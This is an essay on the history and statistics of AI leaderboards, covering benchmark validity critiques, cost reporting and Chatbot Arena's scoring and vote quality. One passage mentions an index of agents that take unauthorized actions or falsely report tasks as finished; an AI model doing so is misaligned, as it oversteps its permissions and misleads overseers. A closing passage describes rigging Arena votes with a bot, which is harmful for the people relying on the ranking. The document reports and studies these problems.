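Dynaboard's users can decide how much performance matters to them, but they have to trust that the platform measures it well. In his 2022 blog post *I dont like leaderboards*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter doubted that many leaderboards measure performance well, especially those for systems that write text. Many of these use BLEU or ROUGE, metrics that count the words and phrases a system's text shares with a reference text. Reiter argued that such metrics are only weakly connected to usefulness in practice. The small differences in score that decide leaderboard ranks may therefore make no difference to users.

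Reiter had a similar objection to the data. Researchers trained many systems to write weather forecasts on a collection called WeatherGov, whose texts came from a rule-based program rather than human forecasters, so the best possible result was a complicated imitation of a program that already existed. He also complained that leaderboards report average quality when users often need a guaranteed minimum. A system that summarizes medical records might do very well on average and still invent a drug dose once in a thousand cases.

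Reiter thought that leaderboards also drew researchers away from problems that produce no score, such as finding out what users want or keeping a system working as the world changes. His post is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own. But if he is right about the metrics, better weights won't help much, because users would be weighing speed and memory against a score that is a poor measure of quality.

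### The case for a single number

Still, a single score is simple, and people can use it without knowing their own utility function. Few users could say how many points of accuracy they would give up to save a gigabyte of memory. Ma and colleagues tried to work out a sensible default, but the rate they got depended heavily on one pair of models.

A fixed score also means the same thing to everyone. If users can choose the weights, developers can too, and they may advertise the weights that put their own models first. Ma and colleagues warn that a Dynascore makes sense only alongside the weights, the model's rank and the other models' scores on the same leaderboard. A Dynascore can also change whenever someone submits a new model, since this affects the exchange rates, whereas a model's accuracy on a fixed test stays the same.

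Artificial Analysis, which runs a current leaderboard, tests models itself and combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the index. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company concedes that the index may not suit every use but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

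These are good arguments against replacing the score with a personal one, but not against Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's main demand, which was to publish model size, energy use and latency next to the score. A ranking by accuracy alone also depends on a choice of weights. It gives these other measures a weight of zero, which suits the archivist much better than the app developer.

### What leaderboards report in 2026

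Leaderboards now publish many of the cost and speed figures that critics asked for. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 65 points, at an average of $26.54 and 41.5 minutes per task. The next model in the table scored 62, at $4.00 and 14.1 minutes per task. The ranking alone doesn't show that the top model cost more than six times as much for three more points.

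Artificial Analysis calculates cost from the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and their price. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, a model that writes longer answers or reasons at greater length therefore costs more per task, even at the same price per token.

Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, added costs to its agent leaderboard in August 2026. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The figures come from jobs that the site's visitors give to agents, so they reflect real use rather than a fixed set of tasks. Later tasks in a session cost more because the agent has to reread more earlier material. Models that people liked and kept using would therefore have looked expensive just because their sessions were longer, so Arena counts at most the first three tasks of a session.

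Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gives these figures for November 22. The words in parentheses are settings for how much effort a model puts into a task.

| Rank | Agent | Index | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | $8.60 | 26.4 min |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | $2.17 | 17.1 min |
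| 8 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | $13.43 | 26.7 min |
| 12 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (High) | 1,244 | $1.55 | 4.8 min |
| 14 | GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 | 6.5 min |

GPT-6 Astra ranks only one place behind Gemini 4 Carbon but costs six times as much and takes longer. Both sites also show the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other is both better and cheaper. It includes Gemini 4 Carbon but not GPT-6 Astra. A reader can rule out every model that is not on the frontier without choosing any weights, and then needs only a budget to pick from the rest.

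Leaderboards have also made some progress toward serving each type of user. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* includes separate indexes for finance, law, healthcare and other fields. Arena has categories for coding, chat and office work, and the rankings can differ considerably between them. When Arena introduced these categories, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eighth overall but third for chat. Whether Arena users' reactions capture usefulness is a separate question, which became a public dispute in 2025.

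Other parts of the demand remain unmet. Artificial Analysis gives sizes only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and its comparison doesn't include energy use. Price is a poor substitute, since a company can cut its prices without making a model more efficient. The cost chart for Arena's ordinary chat leaderboard also leaves out 315 of 427 models, most of them older, because Arena lacks enough cost data for them (Arena, 2026).

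Information about robustness is harder to find than information about price. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, has a separate dashboard for consistency, robustness and safety, but the team has paused adding new models to the leaderboard. In October 2026, Arena introduced an index of how often agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or wrongly present a task as finished, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The main rankings still report overall performance, so they are of little use to someone who needs the guaranteed minimum quality that Reiter demanded.

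## 2021: the argument that benchmarks did not measure what they were said to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test traits such as personality that they can't observe directly. If a spam filter labels 92% of its test emails correctly, that is good evidence that it can sort similar emails but poor evidence that it understands them, since it may only have learned to react to words such as "prize". In 2021 several researchers argued that the field was using its best-known benchmarks to support broad claims of this sort.

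### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE cannot stand for vision or language in general, because each consists of particular data that particular people chose. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in the 1974 picture book that gave the paper its title. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system, with one for carrots and another for tall things, and the last door, labeled "Everything Else", leads outdoors.

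Part of their evidence is how the benchmarks' makers chose the tasks. A test of general ability should start from a theory of what that ability consists of. GLUE's makers instead asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation. ImageNet took its categories, which range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose.

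The data also had limited geographic coverage. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. A model can therefore do well on the test even if it recognizes weddings only as they look in a few countries. Raji and colleagues do not think more data would solve the problem, because the dataset would still be incomplete.

Averaging scores across tasks raises another problem, which they take from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for telling iris species apart, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. The average of the two has no clear meaning. Companies nevertheless drew large conclusions from such averages. In January 2021, Microsoft called it an important milestone toward general AI when its model DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE.

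Raji and colleagues consider benchmarks well suited to specific jobs such as transcribing speech, where people can compare the test with the work itself. For broader abilities, they recommend other methods, including tests of individual skills, analysis of a model's errors, and experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### Can a narrow test predict broad skill?

A test can be informative without containing everything. A pollster interviews 1,000 people to learn about millions, and a short vocabulary test may predict how well a child reads. If models that do well on GLUE also do well on other language tasks, GLUE is useful even though its makers chose its tasks haphazardly. The museum analogy does not address this point, because people don't use museums to make predictions.

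The comparison with polling has a weakness, though, because pollsters sample at random from a known population, but nobody has a list of all language tasks to sample from. Researchers therefore have to check whether each narrow benchmark predicts broad skill.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared how 32 models ranked on single tasks with how they ranked by overall score. The tasks came from VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks that range from recognizing pets to finding signs of disease in medical scans. The paper used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was about 0.60, so a single task agreed with the overall score on roughly 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For a few tasks, the correlation was negative. The overall score also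 includes the task in question, so a single task would probably be worse at predicting rankings on entirely new tasks.

The top place was less stable. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight. They found six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. In a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they looked at separately.

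"The Benchmark Lottery" calls benchmarking a lottery because a method's reputation depends partly on whether the accepted tasks happen to suit it. Most of GLUE's tasks, for example, involve comparing two texts, which favors Transformers because they can process both texts together. If GLUE had used other, equally reasonable tasks, researchers might have put more work into other designs.

The analysis counts changes in rank, not the size of the score gaps between models. Many SuperGLUE models were Transformer variants, and if their scores were close, small differences between tasks would be enough to change the winner. The results therefore give more reason to distrust first place than to distrust the broad order. They also show that Raji and colleagues go too far if they mean that a narrow test can provide no evidence about general ability. But anyone who uses a benchmark to predict general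 ability needs evidence that the prediction holds, and it may stop holding once developers train for the test, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### Passing the test without the skill

A model can also do well on a task without the skill the task is meant to require. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains how this happens in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Online workers wrote many of the sentences, and when asked to contradict one such as "the man is sleeping", many added a negative word such as "not". Models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they saw a negative word. This shortcut fails when the first sentence is "the man is awake" and the second is "the man is not sleeping".

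The usual random split into training and test data does not expose the shortcut, because the workers' habits appear in both parts. A new test set made by the same procedure, like the one Recht and colleagues built for ImageNet, would have the same flaw. Examples must be made in a different way to reveal the shortcut. On such examples, a version of BERT with high accuracy on the ordinary test tended to label "the suspect followed the detective" as implied by "the detective followed the suspect".

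Linzen also objected to the amount of text that leaderboards let models learn from. By his estimates, BERT trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018. In 2019, XLNet used about 13 billion, RoBERTa 28 billion and T5 130 billion. A person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, less than a thousandth of T5's total. T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT, and the two models differed mainly in scale.

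Rogers had already complained that leaderboards gave methods credit for gains that came from more data. Linzen was interested in a different goal, building machines that learn language as efficiently as people do. A design that learned a great deal from 50 million words might be a breakthrough toward that goal and still rank far below T5. He proposed an additional "Generalization Leaderboard", on which all models would learn from the same moderate amount of text, separately in each of several languages. Experts would write the test items, and developers could not train on examples from the same source.

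One objection is that comparing word counts is unfair to machines because children also see and touch the world. Linzen doubted that sensory experience could make up for a more than thousandfold difference, but he thought researchers should test the idea with models that learn from images as well as text. He accepted that the existing rankings could help an engineer who wants a finished model and doesn't care how much text it was trained on. His leaderboard would address a scientific question that GLUE did not, but it would not make GLUE more useful to that engineer.

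### Four conditions for a sound benchmark

By 2021 models had outgrown the language benchmarks as well. The organizers of SuperGLUE had rejected most of the tasks that researchers submitted because BERT already matched people on them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, listed four conditions that a good benchmark should meet:

- **Validity:** a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
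- **Reliable labels:** the reference answers are correct, and the benchmark deals properly with ambiguous questions.
- **Statistical power:** the test can detect any difference between models that matters.
- **Discouraging bias:** the benchmark favors a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them.

They did not think any existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four, and they knew of no simple way to prove validity. At a minimum, the test should cover the full range of language people use in the relevant setting and contain no shortcuts that let a model approach human scores.

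Unclear labels can let a model score higher than people without understanding the sentences any better. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply that Ed ate a sandwich, but some officials have argued otherwise. A model trained on thousands of labeled examples can learn which answer most annotators give, while a person who relies on their own judgment will sometimes disagree with the majority and lose points.

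Statistical power becomes harder to achieve as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand test items are enough to detect the larger gain, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that the smaller one takes about a hundred times as many. The textbook formula for two independent samples gives a lower figure. It makes the number of items proportional to

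*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the accuracy and *d* is the difference to detect. Dividing *d* by ten multiplies the number by 100, but scores near 98% also vary less by chance, so the overall factor is about 12. If both models answer the same items, the factor depends on how often they disagree. Even the lower figure calls for tens of thousands of items, and good labels are expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour.

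They suggest attaching separate bias tests to the main test, because people will not agree on a single definition of bias. Most papers that reported SuperGLUE results left out its gender-bias score, although the organizers required developers to run that test.

### Should people write tests to fool the models?

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more radical change, a benchmark that gets harder as models improve. On its platform, which Dynaboard later extended, a person writes an example that they expect a current model to get wrong, and the model answers at once. If it makes a mistake, other people check that the example is valid and that the model really was wrong. After enough examples, the organizers train a stronger model, often on the new data, and start another round.

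The first four tasks produced these results:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues took these error rates as clear proof that machines were far from mastering language. The rates show that people could find many mistakes, but they don't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary text, because the people writing the test examples were trying to make it fail. A comparison with older tests is more informative. Models that scored over 90% on two standard inference benchmarks could not score above 50% on the second and third rounds of an earlier project that used the same method.

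Bowman and Dahl accepted that the old benchmarks were too easy but objected to choosing test items because a particular model fails on them. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 valid questions, and the reference model, A, gets 100 wrong. The organizers keep only those 100 and use them to test two new models:

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 questions | Accuracy on all questions | Errors on the 100 selected | Accuracy on selected questions |
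|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| C | 60 | 94% | 60 | 40% |

Suppose a benchmark's organizers remove the questions that model A answers correctly. Model B is no better than A but makes different mistakes, mostly on the removed questions, so it ranks far above model C, which has corrected 40 of A's mistakes and made no new ones. Developers could exploit this by making a model different from A instead of better. The benchmark also no longer tests the skills that A has mastered, so nobody would notice if a new model lacked them.

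Kiela and colleagues acknowledged several of these problems. They suggested using a group of different models as the reference, keeping the questions from earlier rounds, and testing on ordinary examples as well, but admitted they could not allow for models that did not exist yet. The method was also more expensive. An example for the earlier inference project cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two older datasets. They hoped that harder tests would last long enough to justify the price.

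The two sides also had different purposes. Kiela and colleagues cared most about the worst case, since a system in a critical role has to cope with unusual input. People who try to fool a model are good at finding input it handles badly, and their examples can help to fix those failures. After four rounds, the hate speech model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests, higher than earlier models. Bowman and Dahl wanted to rank models fairly, and examples selected against one model are a poor basis for that. They accepted occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems, as long as an ordinary test remained the regular measure.

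### How researchers used benchmarks

If a benchmark is a poor measure, the damage depends on how many researchers rely on it. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used records from Papers with Code to study which datasets 26,691 papers on 133 tasks had used. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. Here it is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. With the correction for small samples that Koch and colleagues applied, it amounts to

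*G* = (sum of the differences in use between all pairs of datasets) / ((*n* − 1) × total uses)

where *n* is the number of datasets. If researchers use one dataset 14 times and three others twice each, three of the six pairs differ by 12 and the rest by 0. The coefficient is 36 / (3 × 20), or 0.60.

That was also the median for all tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where its size and even its direction depended on the statistical model. Concentration makes results easier to compare, but it is more worrying given that, in most tasks, they also found that the majority of papers used datasets made for a different task. For example, researchers now use ImageNet to evaluate programs that generate pictures, although its makers designed it for recognizing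 objects. The most popular datasets came from a handful of elite institutions.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked at what researchers said was good about their work. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each and noted every quality the researchers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalize in 89% and efficiency in 84%. In 68% of the papers there was no mention of a social need that the work might serve, and in 98% there was no mention of possible harm.

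The absence of any link to users or society is stronger evidence for the critics than the emphasis on performance, since a paper about a new method can be expected to say how well it performs. That absence also fits Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's complaint that leaderboards ignore what people need. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources, which would help a user with a slow phone, and many presented efficiency as a way to train larger models. The percentages depend partly on judgment, since pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained. Birhane and colleagues also chose influential papers, not typical ones, and did not test whether leaderboards had caused the pattern.

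Kenneth Church had praised DARPA's early speech project but was much less happy with what followed. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, blamed SOTA-chasing on a lack of leadership and on unreliable peer review. They thought the practice left less room for working with other disciplines, or with competitors on shared problems. They also warned that claims of superhuman performance might raise unrealistic hopes and lead to another "AI winter", a period in which disappointed funders withdraw, though none has followed so far.

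Better datasets alone would not change these habits. Thomas and Uminsky recommended using several metrics together, adding qualitative accounts of how a system works in practice, and involving the people it affects. The first resembles Dynaboard's approach, but the other two require information that no leaderboard score contains.

### Do newer benchmarks have better evidence?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of the validity argument. A keyword search and a language model first narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Then 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it tried to measure it, and what evidence its makers gave for its validity.

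About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Many benchmarks for "harmlessness", for example, measured something that people understand in different ways. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Anyone defending a narrow test as a predictor of broader skill would need such a comparison. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, despite Bowman and Dahl's call for statistical power.

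Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many reused material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues point out that when a math contest bans calculators, its organizers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the contest's questions will not predict how well it handles large numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. It gives no comparable figures for the benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticized, so it can't show whether practice has improved since 2021.

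Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers precisely define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, and explain why the chosen tasks represent it. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. Its makers described the problems clearly, wrote new ones, and tested models more than once, but they did not analyze the models' errors or keep a set of questions secret. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of school math. They are more cautious about treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score does not separate these skills.

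## How Chatbot Arena turned votes into a ranking, 2023–2024

Visitors to Chatbot Arena supplied the prompts and judged the answers themselves, so there seemed to be no need to show that the prompts were representative, as there is with the questions on a school math test. It is hard to think of a more direct measure of which model people like better.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or new, and by whether an answer key or a person decides which model did better. Most benchmarks had fixed questions and an answer key, because such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them. Chatbot Arena used new questions, which made contamination less of a worry, and had people judge the answers, so it could cover tasks such as writing a poem or a travel plan. Human judging also meant that Reiter's complaint about metrics that count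 shared words did not apply.

Like Dynabench, Chatbot Arena used live questions from people. But Dynabench's contributors were trying to make a particular model fail, while most visitors to Chatbot Arena just wanted to use or compare chatbots. Bowman and Dahl's objection to questions selected against one model therefore barely applied to the site.

In conference slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction the ultimate metric, which is close to what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky meant by utility. However, visitors used the models for free, so their votes could not reflect what a model would cost them. The main ranking still combined everyone's preferences into a single score for each model.

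### From a student project to the industry's reference ranking

LMSYS, the Large Model Systems Organization, a research group based at UC Berkeley, created Chatbot Arena. The group had made Vicuna, a chatbot derived from Meta's LLaMA, and used GPT-4 to judge it against other models. In the launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the group instead sought a ranking that could cover many models without testing every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and put all models in one order.

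Chatbot Arena opened on April 24, 2023. After a week and 4,700 votes, Vicuna led a table of nine freely available models. OpenAI's GPT-4 joined soon afterward, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) ranks it first after 27,000 votes. Lambert's *ChatBotArena* (2024) reports that the project nearly ended a few months later for lack of support.

By the end of 2024, Chatbot Arena had more than 170 models and two million votes. *A New Service Ranks AI Systems By Forcing Their Bots To Compete* (Low, 2024) reproduces a December Wall Street Journal article about Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, the two doctoral students who ran the site without pay. Joseph Spisak, a product manager at Meta, told the newspaper that "everyone is striving to be at the top of this leaderboard." When a model from the Chinese company 01.AI reached sixth place in October, the company's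 chief executive advertised the result. In November, Google and OpenAI took first place from each other within days.

Researchers also came to rely on the ranking. They built several automatic benchmarks, in which one language model judges the answers of others, and defended the results by showing that they agreed with Chatbot Arena's.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, such as a request for a polite email turning down a job offer. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one model does better. The site reveals the names only after the vote. In the data up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange.

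The organizers asked for comparisons rather than grades because one person's seven out of ten may be another's nine. They discarded conversations that mentioned a model's or company's name, since the voter might then know which model was answering. They also screened for unusual voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a small trial, the screen's stricter setting caught 13 of 25 people who had entered nonsense or repeated themselves, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users.

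### From votes to a score

A model can win 80% of its battles by meeting only weak opponents, so a ranking by win rate would be unfair. The site first addressed this with Elo, the rating system used in chess. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual result − expected result), where *K* determines how much one game counts. Recent games affect the rating more than old ones, which makes sense for people because their skill changes over time.

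Most models stay the same after release, and the organizers had a complete record of the battles. In December 2023 they therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes. This is a statistical model that assigns each competitor one fixed strength, using all results at once and ignoring their order. If *s* is a model's strength, the probability that A beats B is

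P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A))

To get numbers like those in chess, the site multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. The result is the Arena score, *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, A's chance of winning a vote between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

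| Lead in points | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In practice, the votes are known, and a computer searches for the scores that make them most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, the best fit puts A 100 points above B and 200 above C. A should then win 76% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared.

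LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls models' ratings closer together. Suppose model A gets 45 votes, model B gets 25, and 30 are ties. A then scores 60% and leads by 70 rating points, compared with 64% and a lead of 102 if the ties are left out. Lambert thought the site should leave ties out by default for this reason.

### How many votes does a score need?

A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose a new model is matched only against opponents of equal strength, whose scores are known exactly, and nobody votes for a tie. After *n* votes, the model's share of wins, *p*, has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), or 0.5 / √*n* when *p* is one half.

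The model's lead over its opponents is 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The slope of this formula is 400 / (ln 10 × *p*(1 − *p*)), or about 695 when *p* is one half, so each extra percentage point of wins adds about seven points to the score. Multiplying the slope by the error in *p* gives

standard error of the score ≈ 695 × 0.5 / √*n* ≈ 347 / √*n*

If a model wins half its votes, the standard error of its score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction. Lopsided battles are less informative, so a model that wins 90% of its votes has a standard error of about 18 points after 1,000 of them. Ties reduce the error somewhat, while uncertainty about the opponents' scores increases it.

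In the table LMSYS published in December 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,112 points from 15,974 votes, and the open-weight model Tulu 2 had 1,105 from 2,922. By the formula, the seven-point gap has a standard error of about seven, so their order could easily be luck. GPT-4-Turbo's 99-point lead over Claude 2.1 is too large to be luck, with a standard error of about six. For a five-point lead to reach twice its standard error, each model would need almost 40,000 votes.

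Chiang and colleagues allowed for this by letting models share a rank. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The intervals can be wide. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report margins of 18 to 29 points in each direction for four models they submitted in March 2025.

### What the calculation assumes

These margins account only for random sampling error, not for votes that violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that many votes did violate them.

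One assumption is unbiased sampling, which means that the votes counted are a fair sample of those a model would receive. Choosing which votes to count after seeing the results violates this assumption.

Ratings are also comparable only if the mix of prompts stays the same. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. If these were the only two topics and programming made up a fifth of the prompts, GPT-4 would lead by about 85 rating points. At two fifths, it would lead by about 153, although neither model had changed.

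This may have happened in 2023, when the March version of GPT-4 had 1,201 points and the June version that replaced it had about 1,152. Users may have preferred the March version, but the mix of users and prompts might also have changed, and the March version had never been matched against the newest models. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

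The formula also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C. Suppose instead that three models form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and each beats the next 64% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Chiang and colleagues used a type of standard error that remains valid when the formula does not fit the data exactly. It measures how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but a single score per model still cannot represent a cycle.

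Finally, battles must connect all the models, directly or through common opponents. If half the models met only one another, nobody could rank them against the other half. The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 that, however the models are divided into two groups, each group must also have at least one win over the other. For example, a model that has won every battle has no finite best score, because a higher score would always fit the votes better.

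### Choosing which models meet

The site could choose its pairs to get more information from each vote. In the first week, the organizers matched models they believed to be similar in strength, then switched to random pairs for better coverage. Chiang and colleagues later proposed an active sampling rule, which shows a pair more often the more its next vote should narrow the uncertainty about which of the two is better. The probability of choosing a pair is proportional to

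√(*V* / *n*) − √(*V* / (*n* + 1))

where *n* is the number of votes on the pair so far and *V* measures how much its results vary. For two pairs with the same *V*, one with 100 votes and one with 400, the rule picks the first about eight times as often.

Showing some pairs of models more often than others would distort the scores if every vote counted equally. Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of showing that pair. If one pair is twice as likely to be shown as another, each vote on it counts half as much, so the scores are calculated as if all pairs met equally often.

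A simulation based on 213,576 real votes compared the new rule for choosing pairs with random pairing. To estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and the new rule 4,400. For the scores that determine the leaderboard, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and the new rule 16,400, only about 5% fewer. Choosing pairs in a fair and predictable way would therefore have made the ranking only slightly less precise.

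### The rules for unreleased models

On March 1, 2024, the organizers published a policy on which models they would list and how they would test them. Under the May 31 version (LMSYS, 2024), a model could be listed on the public leaderboard only if outsiders could use it, either by downloading it or through an online service. The organizers collected votes on the model until its score was stable, then posted the score. The model's developer could ask to see the score a day earlier.

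Companies could also test models before release. The site showed an unreleased model under an anonymous label until its score was stable or the company withdrew it. LMSYS then privately shared the score and up to 20% of the votes with the company, and removed the model from the site. If the company released the model during the test, the public procedure applied from then on.

Such tests gave developers feedback from real users and let visitors try new models early. In May 2024, people speculated about an anonymous model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. LMSYS told Lambert that excitement over OpenAI's anonymous models had brought in five to ten times as many votes as usual. Lambert still worried that large companies could exploit well-meaning academics for publicity.

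The policy did not limit how many versions a company could test or require it to publish the scores of those it withdrew. LMSYS described its funding as unconditional gifts of money or computing credits. Chiang and colleagues thanked Google, Microsoft and others for supporting the project, and Google also had models in the ranking.

### Who votes, and what do they ask?

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that the prompts might not represent professional use. They also measured only the models' helpfulness, not their safety. They defended the prompts as varied, noting that software had sorted them into 600 topics, none larger than about 1% of the total. Varied prompts can still be skewed, however, and Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 conversations from the site with dozens of questions about *Star Trek*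 and none about Chaucer.

Lambert, who trains language models, was more critical. Companies that pay for human ratings give their raters detailed instructions and, in his experience, discard about a third of the data when they start out. Chatbot Arena accepted votes from anyone and gave hardly any instructions. One visitor asked whether quotas for women in management were morally right and then whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Others asked the models what they were. Lambert thought the ranking mattered to companies that sell chatbots to the public, but he thought most others should test models on their own tasks. He also thought style could matter more than small differences in ability, a suspicion that came up again with Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025.

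To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and much weaker models, looking up facts where necessary. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the difference to voters who overlooked mistakes.

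The check is weaker than it looks because both groups usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Ignoring ties, two people who chose it that often but otherwise voted at random would agree about 67% to 75% of the time. The results show that the crowd could recognize a much better model, but not that it could rank the closely matched models at the top. The crowd also underestimated the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo the win in 81% of their battles, while the students gave it 87% to 89%. On the site's scale, that is a lead of about 250 points instead of 330 to 370.

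In December 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal examined how bad votes could affect the ranking in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They replaced 10% of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. Random votes narrow the gaps between all the models' scores, so they should mostly preserve the order when there are enough votes. This dataset had too few, with about 1,700 appearances per model. The full site had two million votes and was probably less sensitive.

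Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues showed that a developer could usually recognize its own model's answers by checking the probability the model assigned to each word. In their simulation, making 10% of the sampled votes dishonest raised one model from 36th place to 29th. They also got a bot past the site's defenses and cast 100 votes, all ties to avoid doing harm.

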